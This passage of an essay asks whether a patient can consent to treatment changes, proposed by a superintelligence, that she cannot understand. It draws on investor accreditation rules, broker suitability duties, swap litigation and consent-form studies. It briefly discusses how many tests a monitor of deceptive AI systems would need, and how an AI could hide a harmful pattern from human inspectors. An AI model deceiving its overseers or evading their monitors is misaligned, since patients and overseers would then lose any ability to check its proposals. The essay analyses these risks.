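That is a large improvement, and it might be enough for a patient who would otherwise face a 40% chance of death. To bring the chance down to 1 in 10,000, the monitor would have to miss fewer than about 1 in 1,100 deceptive systems. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take about 3,300 independent tests on systems known to be deceptive, with no misses. Researchers could build weaker deceptive systems to test it on, but they would still have to show that a monitor that catches these would also catch a deceptive superintelligence.

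## Tests that decide who may buy risky investments

Mara can't check what the system tells her about the indescribable changes. Someone who buys shares in a private company has a milder version of this problem, because the company may disclose very little and outsiders have few ways to find out more. American law therefore lets only some people buy these shares.

### Who can fend for themselves

A US company that offers shares or bonds to the public must normally register the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and publish detailed information about its business. The Securities Act of 1933 exempts offerings that aren't public, but it doesn't define "public". In *SEC v. Ralston Purina* (1953), the Supreme Court decided whether a maker of animal feed and cereal could use this exemption to sell stock to its own staff. The company said it offered the stock only to "key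 employees", but they included an electrician, a stock clerk and a stenographer.

The Court held that the exemption depends on whether the buyers need the protection of registration. An offering to people who can "fend for themselves" is not public. Some executives might qualify, since their jobs give them access to the kind of information a registered company has to publish. Ralston Purina hadn't shown that its other employees had this access, so it lost.

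Companies couldn't be sure which buyers met this test. In 1982 the SEC adopted Regulation D, whose Rule 501 lists the "accredited investors" to whom companies can sell without registering. Individuals qualify if they earn more than $200,000 a year, or $300,000 as a married couple, or if they have more than $1 million after subtracting debts. Since 2010 their main home hasn't counted toward the $1 million. In 2020 the SEC added people with certain professional credentials, such as the Series 7 license that stockbrokers hold. When the SEC (2020) announced this change, it acknowledged that the rules had excluded people who failed the financial tests "regardless of their financial sophistication".

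Rule 506(b), the most popular exemption, also lets a company sell to up to 35 people who aren't accredited, if each can judge the investment's merits and risks, alone or with a representative's help. According to a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, private companies used this rule to raise about $259 billion in the year to June 2023, through more than 17,000 offerings that were open to individual investors.

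These rules still let people take big financial risks. A person who isn't accredited can put her life savings into one listed company, because that company has to publish its accounts. Unlike a finding of incompetence, the rules restrict the seller and leave the buyer in charge of her own finances. If a company sells to her unlawfully, she can generally demand her money back.

### What inflation did to the thresholds

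The SEC has never raised the thresholds. Consumer prices have more than tripled since 1982, so an income threshold adjusted for inflation would now be above $600,000. The American Action Forum's *The Accredited Investor Definition*, a primer from a Washington think tank, reports that the share of households that qualify has grown from 1.8% in 1982 to almost 20%. Some of this growth reflects real gains in wealth, but the SEC never decided that ten times as many households could now look after themselves.

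Critics disagree about which way to change the rule. Barbara Roper of the Consumer Federation of America thought it already admitted too many people. In Thomson Reuters' *SEC Proposes to Expand Pool of Accredited Investors*, which covers an earlier proposal, she says that millions of accredited investors can't fend for themselves by any reasonable definition. She says they lack the influence to get information that companies keep private, the sophistication to assess an offering without it, and the money to withstand the losses.

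Others think the rule excludes the wrong people. An economics teacher with modest savings can't buy these investments, while a man who inherits $2 million immediately qualifies as an accredited investor, even if he has never read a balance sheet.

### The move toward an exam

The *Equal Opportunity for All Investors Act of 2025* (H.R. 3339), which passed the U.S. House in July 2025, would let people qualify to buy risky investments by passing a test. The SEC would have to establish the exam within a year and offer it to the public free of charge. Candidates would have to show that they understood financial statements, corporate governance, conflicts of interest and the different types of securities, as well as the special risks of private investments, such as debt, difficulty in selling and subjective valuations.

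Under the bill, the exam should be hard enough, but not so hard that a financially sophisticated person would be likely to fail. This standard protects sophisticated candidates but doesn't limit how many others pass. Suppose 20 of every 100 candidates are sophisticated, and the exam passes 19 of them along with 32 of the other 80. The exam meets the standard, yet only 19 of the 51 people who pass, about 37%, are sophisticated. The bill also requires candidates to demonstrate competency, but leaves the SEC to decide how much is enough.

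The House passed a broader bill, the INVEST Act, by 302 to 123 in December 2025 (Juarez, *House Passes Bipartisan Capital Formation Package*). It too would add an exam, along with ways to qualify through licenses, education or experience, and would adjust the financial thresholds for inflation. The American Action Forum calls the bill's future uncertain because Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee were planning their own legislation.

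The SEC has been moving in the same direction. Proskauer's *SEC Holds Roundtable on the Retailization of Private/Alternative Investments* describes a discussion of whether to base the definition directly on sophistication. *The SEC's Ambitious Deregulatory Rulemaking Agenda* (2026), a memorandum from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, reports that the SEC's July 2026 agenda included possible amendments to the definition, which the agency planned to propose in the fall.

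On September 30, 2026, the SEC (2026) formally proposed letting more investment advisers charge performance fees and loosening the rules for interval funds, which buy back investors' shares only at set times. It also asked the public whether it should accept an exam that FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, would develop, but it did not formally propose one. It asked the same question about certified public accountants, chartered financial analysts, certified financial planners, and people with FINRA's licenses for investment bankers and research analysts.

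*SEC Takes Two-Track Approach to Private Assets* (Hunter, 2026) describes the exam under consideration. Anyone 18 or older could pay about $100 to answer roughly 75 multiple-choice questions in two hours, and a pass would last ten years.

Alois (2026) reports in *Robinhood CEO Advocates On Behalf Of Accredited Investor Expansion, Exam* that the public has 60 days to comment after the notices appear in the Federal Register, and that the SEC was still taking comments on November 30. The main professional body for American accountants supports letting CPAs qualify, according to O'Bannon (2026) in *SEC Proposal Would Include CPAs as Accredited Investors*. Advisor Perspectives' opinion piece *The SEC Should Protect Investors, Not Private Funds* (2026) objects that the SEC's plans would make it much easier for private funds to draw on ordinary people's savings.

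A pass that lasts ten years is unlike a clinical finding of capacity, which applies to one decision at one time. An investor could pass at 70, develop dementia at 75 and still be accredited at 79. She could also use the same pass to buy a simple loan or a stake in a very complicated fund. Almazora (2026), in *SEC floats CFP route to accredited investor status*, explains that the performance-fee proposal would let any accredited investor agree to pay these fees. Advisers can now charge them mainly to clients with a net worth above $2.7 million or $1.4 million under the adviser's management. If the SEC adopts both ideas, passing one exam would also qualify people for a fee arrangement previously limited to much richer clients.

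### Knowledge, information and the ability to bear a loss

Roper's complaint combines three qualities that the law often conflates. *Ralston Purina* was mostly about access to information, the proposed exam would test knowledge, and the wealth thresholds are supposed to show that a person can afford the loss.

Financial knowledge is of limited use without information about the company. An accountant who has never seen a company's books knows what to ask for but can't tell whether the company is solvent. If Ralston Purina had given the stenographer its accounts, she might not have been able to understand them. Someone with both knowledge and information has a reasonable chance of judging an offering well.

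Even a very good exam wouldn't supply the missing information. Hunter reports that at the end of 2025, more than half of interval fund assets were classified as "Level 3", which means they rarely trade and so are valued largely on assumptions and judgment. A candidate could pass an exam on this without knowing whether a particular fund's assumptions are reasonable, and if they are too optimistic, she may pay too much for her shares.

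The law can let people buy investments they know nothing about because they can bear the loss, even though this ability doesn't help them judge an offering. That isn't necessarily a flaw. If a billionaire wants to put $10,000 into a company she knows nothing about, there seems to be little reason to stop her.

But wealth is a poor measure of this ability too, because the ability depends on how much a person would have left after a loss. Rule 501 sets a minimum for a person's wealth but no maximum for how much of it she can invest. A retired couple with exactly enough to qualify could put everything they have apart from their home into one startup and lose it all. A nurse with $100,000 who wants to invest $2,000, and can't lose more than that, would still have at least $98,000, but she doesn't qualify.

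A cap on the investment would deal with this directly. Cleary Gottlieb describes suggestions that people who aren't accredited could invest up to about 10% of their income or net worth. A Senate bill from the previous Congress would have allowed 10% of a person's investments, income or net worth excluding the home, whichever was greatest. Someone with $40,000 in investments, an income of $60,000 and a net worth of $150,000 excluding her home could invest up to $15,000. If she lost it all, she would still have $135,000 of that net worth, so it wouldn't matter whether she understood the investment.

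Cleary Gottlieb calls this a "sliding scale approach". Like the risk-relative standard of competence, it requires more of the investor when the risk is larger, but it requires no understanding when the possible loss is small.

### Do richer or better-informed people choose better?

SEC Chairman Paul Atkins, whom Almazora quotes, thinks financial thresholds are not the only sign that someone can assess an investment. The research suggests they are a weak sign, and exam scores may not be much better.

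In *Down or Out*, Calvet, Campbell and Sodini (2007) studied the finances of Swedish households. Households with signs of financial sophistication, such as greater wealth and more education, invested more efficiently. But they also took more risk, and overall they lost more in returns from failing to diversify. Any link between wealth and skill is also hard to interpret, since good investing makes people richer.

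Test scores do seem to predict some choices. *IQ, Trading Behavior, and Performance* (Grinblatt, Keloharju and Linnainmaa, 2012) compared Finnish men's trades with their scores on the army's intelligence test. Men with high scores were better at picking stocks and timing their trades. However, an intelligence test doesn't measure financial knowledge, and people can't easily prepare for it the way they would for a FINRA exam.

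The evidence on financial knowledge is more mixed. *Financial Literacy, Financial Education, and Downstream Financial Behaviors* (Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer, 2014) pooled 201 earlier studies and found that teaching people about finance explained only 0.1% of the variation in their later financial behavior. People who scored well on literacy tests tended to behave better, but this link shrank sharply once the researchers accounted for traits such as a tendency to plan ahead. Kaiser, Lusardi and colleagues (2022) later analyzed 76 randomized experiments and found that financial education improved both knowledge and behavior.

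*Do Financial Experts Make Better Investment Decisions?* (Bodnaruk and Simonov, 2015) comes closest to separating the effect of financial knowledge from that of information. It examines how mutual fund managers invested their own money. The managers didn't outperform comparable investors or diversify better, but they did much better with stocks that their funds also held, where they had better information than other people. This supports the emphasis on access to information in *Ralston Purina* and counts against the idea that a general exam could replace that access.

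None of these studies shows how people who pass FINRA's exam would choose among private offerings. The SEC could let them invest on a trial basis and compare their results with those of people who qualified by wealth, but private investments can take years to succeed or fail.

### The fairness objection

Many critics care more about who is allowed to buy these investments than about whether buyers choose well. Andrew Ross Sorkin, quoted by the American Action Forum, complains that the richest households get "privileged entry into private markets" and take most of the gains before anyone else can buy. In a March 2026 speech published by Mondo Visione, Atkins said that "the presence of risk is not grounds for the perpetuation of exclusion."

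Vlad Tenev, who runs the trading app Robinhood and so has a commercial interest in who may invest, argues that exclusion costs people more than it used to. According to Alois, Tenev points out that Apple went public in 1980 at a valuation of around $1.8 billion and Amazon in 1997 at less than half a billion, whereas successful companies now stay private much longer.

One reply is that people outside the private markets may not be missing much. Apple and Amazon are famous because they succeeded, so they don't show how private investments do on average, and the American Action Forum says it is still unclear whether that average is better than for public investments. The best opportunities may also go to investors with connections. A company that professionals are eager to fund has little reason to look for small investors, so a disproportionate share of the offerings that reach newcomers could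 be ones that professionals turned down.

This reply is a good reason to warn people, but not to treat them differently because of their wealth. The teacher can fairly ask why the law should protect her from bad offerings and leave the heir free to buy them. The best answer is that he can absorb a loss that would ruin her. That justifies capping how much she invests, but not excluding her. A cap would meet most of the objection, though a rich investor could still buy more of a successful company than she could.

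### Which test could Mara pass?

Under the reasoning in *Ralston Purina*, Mara looks more like an executive than a stenographer, because the system hides nothing from her and answers all her questions. But the Court could treat access to information as protection because executives can generally understand the information they receive. Mara has access and still can't learn what the changes are.

A regulator could set an exam for patients who want treatments like hers. Like a capacity interview, the exam couldn't cover the changes themselves unless the system wrote the questions and marked the answers, and then no human could check the marking.

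That doesn't rule out an exam altogether. FINRA's examiners can ask what makes startups risky without knowing whether a particular startup will succeed. Examiners could likewise ask Mara about survival odds, how an AI system might mislead her, and what accepting a permanent change would mean. The exam in H.R. 3339 would even cover "information asymmetry", where the seller knows more than the buyer, and Mara could answer questions about that very well.

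Passing an exam would be less useful to Mara than to an investor. An investor who has learned why cash flow matters can ask a company for its figures and refuse to invest if she doesn't get them. Mara can ask what the changes are, but she already knows the answer won't help her. An exam could show that she understood what sort of gamble she was taking without making her better at judging whether to take it.

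A test of a person's ability to bear a loss looks more promising, because it doesn't require anyone to understand the proposal. A superintelligence might run an investment fund by methods no human can follow. Someone with $100,000 in savings who invests $1,000, and can't owe anything more, would still know that she will have at least $99,000 left. She doesn't have to know what the fund buys or why, because the effect on her savings comes in dollars and she knows the most she can lose.

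Mara has no such limit. She can't risk only 1% of herself, and the changes may be permanent. An investor who loses money in one investment still has their other savings, but a change to what Mara values could affect everything she has. It might even alter how she feels about the loss, so she could not say in advance whether the person who had to bear it would mind.

Her illness does limit what she could lose by *dying*. The standard treatment gives her only a 60 in 100 chance of survival, so if nothing could be worse for her than death, the most she gives up by choosing the new treatment is that chance. A patient whose standard treatment worked 5 times in 100 would have even less to lose. The sickest patients would pass this kind of test most easily, much as the richest investors do now.

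But this works only if survival with the changes can't be worse than death. If it can, the possible loss has no known limit, and being close to death doesn't make a patient better able to bear it. If the system assured Mara that the changes aren't that bad, she could work out the most she stood to lose, but she would be relying on the system for a figure that the test was supposed to let her do without.

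## Duties on those who sell or recommend complex investments

The law can also protect investors by regulating the people who advise them. Under a suitability duty, a seller or adviser may recommend only investments that fit the client. The client doesn't have to be rich or pass an exam, because the duty depends mostly on what the adviser knows.

### What American brokers have to understand

FINRA's *2111. Suitability* imposes three duties on American brokers. One of them, the reasonable-basis duty, requires a broker to investigate an investment until she understands its potential risks and rewards, and to have good reason to think it would suit at least some investors. This duty applies even before she has a particular customer in mind. If she recommends something she doesn't understand, she breaks the rule even if the investment is good.

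A broker who recommends a complex investment has to understand it herself. FINRA explains in its guidance that if she doesn't, she may violate its suitability rule even if her firm's product committee has approved the product. She can generally rely on the firm's explanation of the risks, but if she is still unsure about them, she has to find out more.

The customer-specific duty requires a person recommending an investment to have good reason to think it suits the particular customer, given facts such as the customer's age, finances, goals and tolerance for risk. A fund that locks up money for ten years may suit a 40-year-old saving for retirement but not an 80-year-old who may soon have to pay for care.

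The quantitative duty covers a series of recommendations. Suppose a broker recommends so many trades in a $50,000 account that the costs reach $10,000 a year. Each trade might be sensible by itself, but the account would have to earn 20% a year before costs to break even.

A broker can't escape these duties with a disclaimer. An exemption for institutional customers, which include anyone with at least $50 million in assets, removes only the customer-specific duty. The broker must still understand what she recommends, however expert the customer is. The exemption applies only if the broker reasonably believes that the customer can evaluate the risks independently and the customer states that it is using its own judgment. FINRA adds that a customer may be capable in general and still unable to understand a particular product, in which case the customer-specific duty remains.

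Since 2020, an SEC rule, *Regulation best interest*, has governed recommendations to people investing for themselves or their families, in place of FINRA's rule. Its care obligation has the same three parts but is stricter. The broker must understand the costs as well as the risks and rewards, and the recommendation must be in the customer's best interest and not put the broker's interest first. The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* says that professionals must personally understand an investment before recommending it, and that they would have difficulty meeting the standard without considering reasonably available alternatives.

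### Suitability and appropriateness in Europe

MiFID II, the European Union's main law on investment services, has two tests. A firm that gives advice or manages a client's portfolio must assess suitability by asking about the client's knowledge and experience, goals, and ability to bear losses. A firm that sells a complex product without advice must assess appropriateness, which covers only knowledge and experience. If the product seems inappropriate, the firm must warn the client, but she may still buy it. Neither test applies when a client asks a firm to buy something simple, such as ordinary listed shares.

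The European suitability test demands more of the client than the American one. Under the detailed rules that accompany MiFID II, an adviser may recommend an investment only if the client has the experience and knowledge to understand its risks. An adviser therefore can't recommend a product that the client can't understand, even if it would be good for her. She might still be able to buy it without advice after a warning.

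These tests nearly changed in 2026. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on an investor protection directive, part of the Retail Investment Strategy. Parliament unexpectedly rejected the directive in November 2026 by 300 votes to 286, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Kapitalmärkte*. The Parliament research service's (EPRS) *Plenary round-up* (2026) reports that members adopted a separate regulation on key information documents for investors, and that the directive is now with the Council, which represents national governments. The two sides could still negotiate changes, but the existing tests remain in force for now.

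Mulder (2026), in *EU Friday*, blames the directive's failure on the fund industry, which had lobbied against it. The directive would have made fund managers show that their products gave value for money. But *Ostfriesen-Zeitung* reports that most of the votes against it came from the left, where some members thought it protected investors too little. René Repasi, who leads Germany's Social Democrats in the European Parliament, said it would have overloaded consumers with information. He also objected that it didn't include a ban on the commissions that banks and insurers pay to people who sell their products.

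### The spread ladder swap

Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, went further than either set of rules in *Bankenhaftung aus Anlageberatung* (2011), a case about a bet on interest rates. In 2005 Deutsche Bank had recommended a "CMS spread ladder swap" to its client Ille Papier-Service, a medium-sized maker of hygiene products.

The two sides agreed to exchange interest payments for five years on a notional sum of €2 million, which neither actually lent to the other. The bank paid a fixed 3% a year. Ille paid 1.5% in the first year and then a variable rate:

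r(t) = r(t − 1) + 3 × [k(t) − s(t)]

Here r(t) is Ille's rate for one period and r(t − 1) is its rate for the period before. The spread, s(t), is the ten-year swap rate minus the two-year swap rate, and k(t) is a benchmark that the contract set for each period. Ille's rate couldn't fall below zero.

Suppose the benchmark is 0.8% throughout. If the spread stays at 1%, Ille's rate drops by 0.6 points each period until it reaches zero, and the company then gains €60,000 a year, its maximum gain. If the spread narrows to 0.2%, the rate rises by 1.8 points each period, from 1.5% to 3.3%, 5.1%, 6.9% and 8.7%. At 8.7%, Ille loses €114,000 a year, and the loss keeps growing because the formula adds each increase to the previous period's rate and has no cap.

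Ille got out of the swap early at a heavy loss and sued. It lost in two lower courts before the Bundesgerichtshof awarded it about €540,000. *Passion to Inform*, a case note, attributes the great public interest in the judgment to the many companies and public bodies that had signed similar swaps.

Anyone who can do school arithmetic can apply the swap's formula, but applying it doesn't show how likely the spread is to narrow. Clifford Chance's *New Information and Disclosure Requirements for Banks* (2011) explains that the court required the bank to make clear that the danger of unlimited loss was real and not just "theoretical". The bank also had to ask how much risk Ille wanted to take, unless it already knew. The Ille employee who dealt with the bank had a degree in economics, but the court thought this alone didn't show that she knew this swap's particular risks.

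The court said that for a product this complex, the bank had to give its client, Ille, essentially the same knowledge of the risk as the bank itself had. Otherwise Ille couldn't decide for itself whether to accept the bet. Ille needed to know how the danger compared with the possible gain, but it didn't need to learn how to build pricing models.

The bank also had a conflict of interest. The swap was worth about minus €80,000 to Ille on the day of the deal, and the bank hadn't disclosed this, according to Mondaq's *Deutsche Bank Liable in Misselling Suit About Spread Ladder Swaps*. A bank doesn't normally have to tell clients that it profits from its own products, because they can work that out. But Clifford Chance explains that this bank had deliberately designed the risks to Ille's disadvantage so that it could sell them on. Ille couldn't see this from the formula, and its adviser was the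 other party to the swap.

The court later extended the duty to disclose hidden conflicts to cover other swaps. Clifford Chance's *BGH* (2016) describes this duty as a third part of an adviser's liability, alongside the duties to recommend suitable products and explain them properly. Allen & Overy's *German Federal Court of Justice limits banks' disclosure obligations for swap transactions* shows that the court has also limited what banks must disclose. The 2011 judgment therefore did not create a general rule that every client must know as much as the bank.

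### Procter & Gamble's bargain

An American judge gave less protection to a much larger company, Procter & Gamble, which had entered into two swaps with Bankers Trust and lost heavily when interest rates rose in 1994. Under one swap's formula, a one-percentage-point rise in the five-year Treasury yield could add about 17 percentage points to the rate the company paid.

In *Procter & Gamble Co. v. Bankers Trust Co.* (1996), the US District Court for the Southern District of Ohio held that the bank had no fiduciary duty to Procter & Gamble, meaning a duty to put Procter & Gamble's interests first. American Banker's *P&G Settlement a Huge Victory for Derivatives* reports that Judge John Feikens ruled this way because two sophisticated companies were dealing with each other as businesses.

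Sophisticated buyers have some protection. American Banker's *Comment* points out that Feikens dismissed twelve of Procter & Gamble's grounds for recovery but kept its fraud claim, and that he found a duty to disclose material information even without a fiduciary relationship. The company also had evidence that was embarrassing for the bank. *The Bankers Trust Tapes* (Holland, Himelstein and Schiller, 1995) quotes a bank employee saying that the client "would never be able to know how much money was taken out". The parties settled before a jury could decide whether this was fraud or, as the economist Merton Miller suggested, ordinary traders' talk.

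The clients in the two cases differed in size, and the courts also saw the bank's role differently. German courts usually treat a bank that presents investments to a client as having agreed to advise that client, whereas Feikens saw two businesses making a deal. It seems reasonable to expect a company like Procter & Gamble to work out what a formula could cost it, or to pay someone who can, but less reasonable to expect it to discover what the bank knows and keeps to itself. The two courts held fairly similar views on such undisclosed knowledge.

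### When full disclosure doesn't help

An expert could have valued either of these swaps. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) describes investments that an expert might be unable to value even if the seller hands over the full contract.

Arora and colleagues study derivatives that pay out according to how many loans in a pool default. They show that these products can make a seller's private knowledge more harmful. Economists have usually thought the opposite, partly because pooling spreads the bad loans around.

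In a hypothetical example, a bank has 1,000 mortgages. It knows that 100 of them are "lemons" that will certainly default, while each of the others has a 10% chance of defaulting. It creates 100 derivatives, each linked to 100 mortgages, and uses every mortgage in ten derivatives. A derivative pays $1 million unless more than 35 of its mortgages default.

If the bank assigns mortgages at random, a typical derivative contains 10 lemons. About 9 of its other 90 mortgages will also default, for a total of about 19, so the derivative will almost certainly pay. But the bank could pick ten derivatives and put 40 lemons in each. About 6 of the other 60 mortgages in each would also default, for a total of about 46, so these ten would almost certainly pay nothing.

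The buyers know the payment terms, how many mortgages are lemons, and which mortgages are in each derivative, but not which mortgages are the lemons. Simple counts won't help them detect tampering, since every derivative contains 100 mortgages and every mortgage appears ten times. The only sign of it is that one group of mortgages appears together too often in one group of derivatives.

Computer scientists would draw this as a graph, with a dot for each mortgage and each derivative and a line wherever a derivative contains a mortgage. The bank has planted a "dense subgraph", a cluster of dots with unusually many lines between them. To find it by brute force, a buyer would have to check about 17 trillion possible groups of ten derivatives. If the bank had tampered with 100 derivatives out of 1,000, there would be roughly 10¹⁴⁰ groups to check.

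A clever method might avoid most of that work, and a computer could probably find the cluster in an example this small. Arora and colleagues therefore assume that, for large graphs and clusters of a suitable size and density, no feasible computation can reliably tell a random graph from one with a planted cluster. This assumption is unproven, and a fast enough method for finding the clusters would remove the problem.

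If the assumption holds, honest sellers suffer too. A buyer who suspects that ten of the 100 derivatives may be worthless, but can't tell which, should pay no more than about $900,000 for each. This is true even if the bank assigned the mortgages at random, because it can't easily prove that it did.

Buyers already have the whole contract, so publishing more of it wouldn't help. But if the bank named the ten derivatives, a clerk could confirm the overlap by counting. The pattern is opaque rather than incomprehensible, because a human could follow it once someone pointed it out. Alternatively, someone other than the seller could assign the mortgages by lottery, which would protect buyers without telling them anything new.

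The bank also doesn't have to be more intelligent than its buyers. Because a cluster is easy to plant but hard to find, even a buyer helped by a superintelligence might fail to find it if the assumption is true. This is a reason not to take much comfort from Mara's doctors being able to inspect the system as much as they like. They could still miss a harmful pattern that they would recognize at once if they saw it.

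### Could anyone enforce a duty to Mara?

If the law put a suitability duty like FINRA's on anyone who recommends a medical treatment, Mara's doctor couldn't recommend the new treatment, because she doesn't understand its risks. She couldn't rely on the superintelligence's approval instead, just as a broker can't rely on a product committee's.

The system might satisfy the American duties. It understands what the treatment does, and it could learn enough about Mara's illness and values to judge whether the treatment suits her. She would have to answer questions about herself, but she wouldn't have to understand the indescribable changes. The quantitative duty might also be useful if the system proposed a series of treatments that were each acceptable but together left little of the person she had been.

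The European test would be harder to meet, because Mara doesn't have the knowledge to understand all the risks. The German standard would also be harder to meet. The system could tell her roughly how bad the worst outcome would be and who profits if she accepts, which would cover part of what Deutsche Bank failed to explain. But she would still know far less about the danger than the system does. If advisers must always close that gap, the system can't recommend the treatment to anyone.

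Feikens's reason for finding that Procter & Gamble was owed no fiduciary duty wouldn't excuse the system, because no human deals with a superintelligence as an equal. So the case for putting the burden on the stronger party is at least as strong for Mara as it was for Ille.

A suitability duty wouldn't by itself make her consent valid, but it could strengthen the case for letting people consent to changes they can't understand. Part of the worry about letting them do so was that they might accept proposals from much worse systems, and an effective duty would keep many of those proposals from reaching them.

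The duty works only if a regulator or court can judge the adviser afterwards, though. The judges in Ille's case could follow the formula, and someone could calculate that the swap was worth minus €80,000 on the first day. No human could make a similar calculation for Mara's treatment. Her outcome wouldn't settle the matter either, because a good recommendation can turn out badly. FINRA, for example, judges a recommendation by whether it was suitable when the broker made it. A court therefore has to examine the adviser's reasons, which here depend on changes that no judge or expert witness can understand.

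A court could still check whether the system had asked about Mara's values and looked for treatments whose effects she could understand. It could also look for a bad motive. FINRA lists brokers who broke the suitability rule by choosing products for their commissions. Similarly, a court could punish a company whose system favored profitable treatments, even if the court knew nothing about the changes. It could catch careless or self-interested advice this way, but not an honest mistake about whether the changes were good for her.

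Enforcing these duties also requires someone to complain. Ille knew it had lost money, and the court could order the money repaid. If the treatment harmed Mara in a way that neither she nor her doctors could recognize, she would have no reason to sue. Even if she did sue and won, damages wouldn't undo the changes.

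## Simplified explanations and what they leave out

A good explanation before the treatment would help Mara more than a lawsuit after it. A good doctor explains the facts that matter about an operation in words the patient can follow, and no doctor tells a patient every fact. If the superintelligence could explain the indescribable changes this way, Mara might learn enough to decide without understanding them as the system does.

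### What doctors must disclose

The UK Supreme Court set out the current British rule in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, and there was a 9 to 10% chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. This is an emergency for both mother and baby, although it rarely does the baby lasting harm. Her obstetrician, Dr. McLellan, didn't warn her about the risk. The baby suffered severe injuries at birth, and Montgomery sued.

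The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a recommended treatment, and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or ought to know that this particular patient would. Whether a risk is material does not depend only on how likely it is. The justices cited an Australian case in which a risk of blindness in one eye mattered more than usual because the patient was already blind in the other.

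Doctors must also make the information comprehensible. They don't meet their duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" that she can't be expected to grasp, or by getting her to sign a form. A patient may decline to hear about the risks. A doctor may withhold them if telling her would seriously damage her health, but not because she might make a choice the doctor disagrees with.

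McLellan testified that she didn't tell diabetic women about the risk because most of them would then ask for a caesarean, which she thought was against their interests. This helped Montgomery win because it was good evidence that she would have chosen a caesarean if she had known about the risk. The court found that her baby would then have been born unharmed.

The changes in Mara's treatment are clearly material, because according to the system she would care about them. But nobody can explain them in terms she can understand. The justices had no reason to consider such a case, and they thought it wrong to assume that patients can't understand medical matters. Mara's doctors have probably taken reasonable care if they tell her to expect large changes that nobody can describe. That would protect them from a claim of negligence, the issue in *Montgomery*, but she still wouldn't know what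 she was agreeing to.

### How much simpler explanations help

Ordinary patients can usually understand more than they do, as the gains from Emanuel and colleagues' shorter consent form suggest. Short forms are better partly because people are less likely to finish long ones. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Readability and Quality*, a study of plastic surgery forms, puts the ideal limit at 1,250 words.

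Conversation seems to help too. In *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients*, Vossberg, Rolfes and colleagues (2026) describe a systematic review by Nishimura and colleagues, which found that longer discussions and improved forms were especially useful. The paper also cites Dunn and Jeste, who suggested correcting patients' mistakes and letting them try again. This is the idea behind "teach-back", in which the patient explains the treatment in her own words and the doctor corrects any mistakes.

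Vossberg and colleagues found no evidence that visual aids helped people with early Alzheimer's disease understand a hypothetical drug treatment. They interviewed 30 patients using the MacCAT-T and showed 14 of them a brain scan, a diagram and the drug's actual packaging. These patients averaged 4.85 out of 6 for understanding, compared with 5.27 for the 16 who had no aids. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the study was too small to rule out a benefit. All the patients who saw the aids in a pilot had called them helpful, so patients' opinions of an explanation may be a poor guide to what they have learned from it.

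### Consent forms written by language models

Doctors can now ask a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to write or simplify a form. *Quality, readability, and information fidelity* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared forms that doctors at a Beijing hospital had written for 70 rheumatology patients with forms that the model DeepSeek-V4-pro wrote from the same records. Three rheumatologists scored the forms without knowing who or what had written them.

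| | Model | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Median overall score | 60 | 50 |
| Median score for alternatives | 5 | 1 |
| Forms with invented claims about the patient | 27.1% | 0% |
| Forms with inaccuracies | 10.0% | 7.1% |
| Forms with omissions | 8.6% | 20.0% |

The differences in inaccuracies and omissions could be due to chance. The doctors scored low on alternatives, which are part of what *Montgomery* requires in Britain. The model covered alternatives much better, but it also presented guesses about patients as facts. These guesses were often medically plausible, so a patient would have had little reason to question them. The model's forms were also slightly harder to read.

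Models can write more simply when asked. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Surgical Consent Forms in Non-English Language* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT-4o rewrote liver surgery consent forms from seven Korean hospitals for a seventh-grade reader, with an instruction to keep all essential information. The average sentence shrank from 15 words to 9. Surgeons rated the new descriptions of risk lower than the originals, although the difference was statistically significant in only one of two analyses. The model generally kept the list of complications but often dropped details about how serious they were, when they were likely to occur and what doctors would do about them.

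A patient could easily miss an omission like this. *Digitalizing informed consent in healthcare* reports that medical professionals were generally more critical of ChatGPT's simplified documents than other readers were. Professionals know what a full description of the risks would contain, so they may have noticed what was missing. They may also have disliked the plain language itself, since the surgeons in Oh and colleagues' study found the new forms less professional.

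It is less clear whether patients who use these tools understand more. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* reviews studies in which models made surgical forms shorter or easier to read, and reports that none showed that patients understood more or made better decisions. In a study described in *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*, over 80% of participants said that a model's summaries of cancer trial forms had improved their understanding. Such self-reports are weak evidence, since Emanuel and colleagues' readers felt much better informed than they were.

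Tools that talk to patients or guide them through the consent process have better results. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert et al., 2026) reviewed 33 studies, including a few randomized trials of such tools. Patients who had help from AI understood the risks of a procedure better than patients whose doctors led the process. In a trial of counseling before vasectomies, providers also rated the AI group's understanding higher (8.8 against 6.7), and consultations were about three minutes shorter. The trials had some risk of bias because patients could tell whether they were using AI.

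*Empowering Patient Autonomy* (Allen, Levy and Wilkinson, 2025) proposes combining such tools with human oversight. A patient first talks to her doctor about her goals, then discusses the treatment with a language model for as long as she likes. The model writes a report of her questions and anything she seems not to have understood. Her doctor reads it and talks to her again before she consents. This is sensible for liver surgery because the doctor can catch the model's mistakes, but Mara's doctor could check only what the system had told her about the ordinary effects.

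### When a summary is good enough

Readability scores and expert ratings don't determine whether a summary has left out something that matters to a particular patient. A more direct test is whether the missing details could change her decision. Let D(S) be the set of full descriptions of a treatment that are consistent with a true summary S. For each description d, let choice(d) be what the patient would choose if she understood all of d. The summary is good enough for her if

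choice(d) = choice(d′) for every d and d′ in D(S)

In other words, whichever full description turns out to be true, she would make the same choice.

Suppose the system sums up Mara's new treatment as "a ninety percent chance of twenty more years", and the standard treatment gives her a 60% chance of the same twenty years. Suppose also that she has children and that, for once, humans can describe the possible changes. On the same scale as before, with death at 0 and twenty years as she is now at 1, let v be the value, by her present preferences, of twenty years with the changes. The new treatment is better for her if 0.9v > 0.6, so v must be above about 0.67. All three of these descriptions fit the summary:

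| What else the treatment does | v | 0.9v | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.90 | New treatment |
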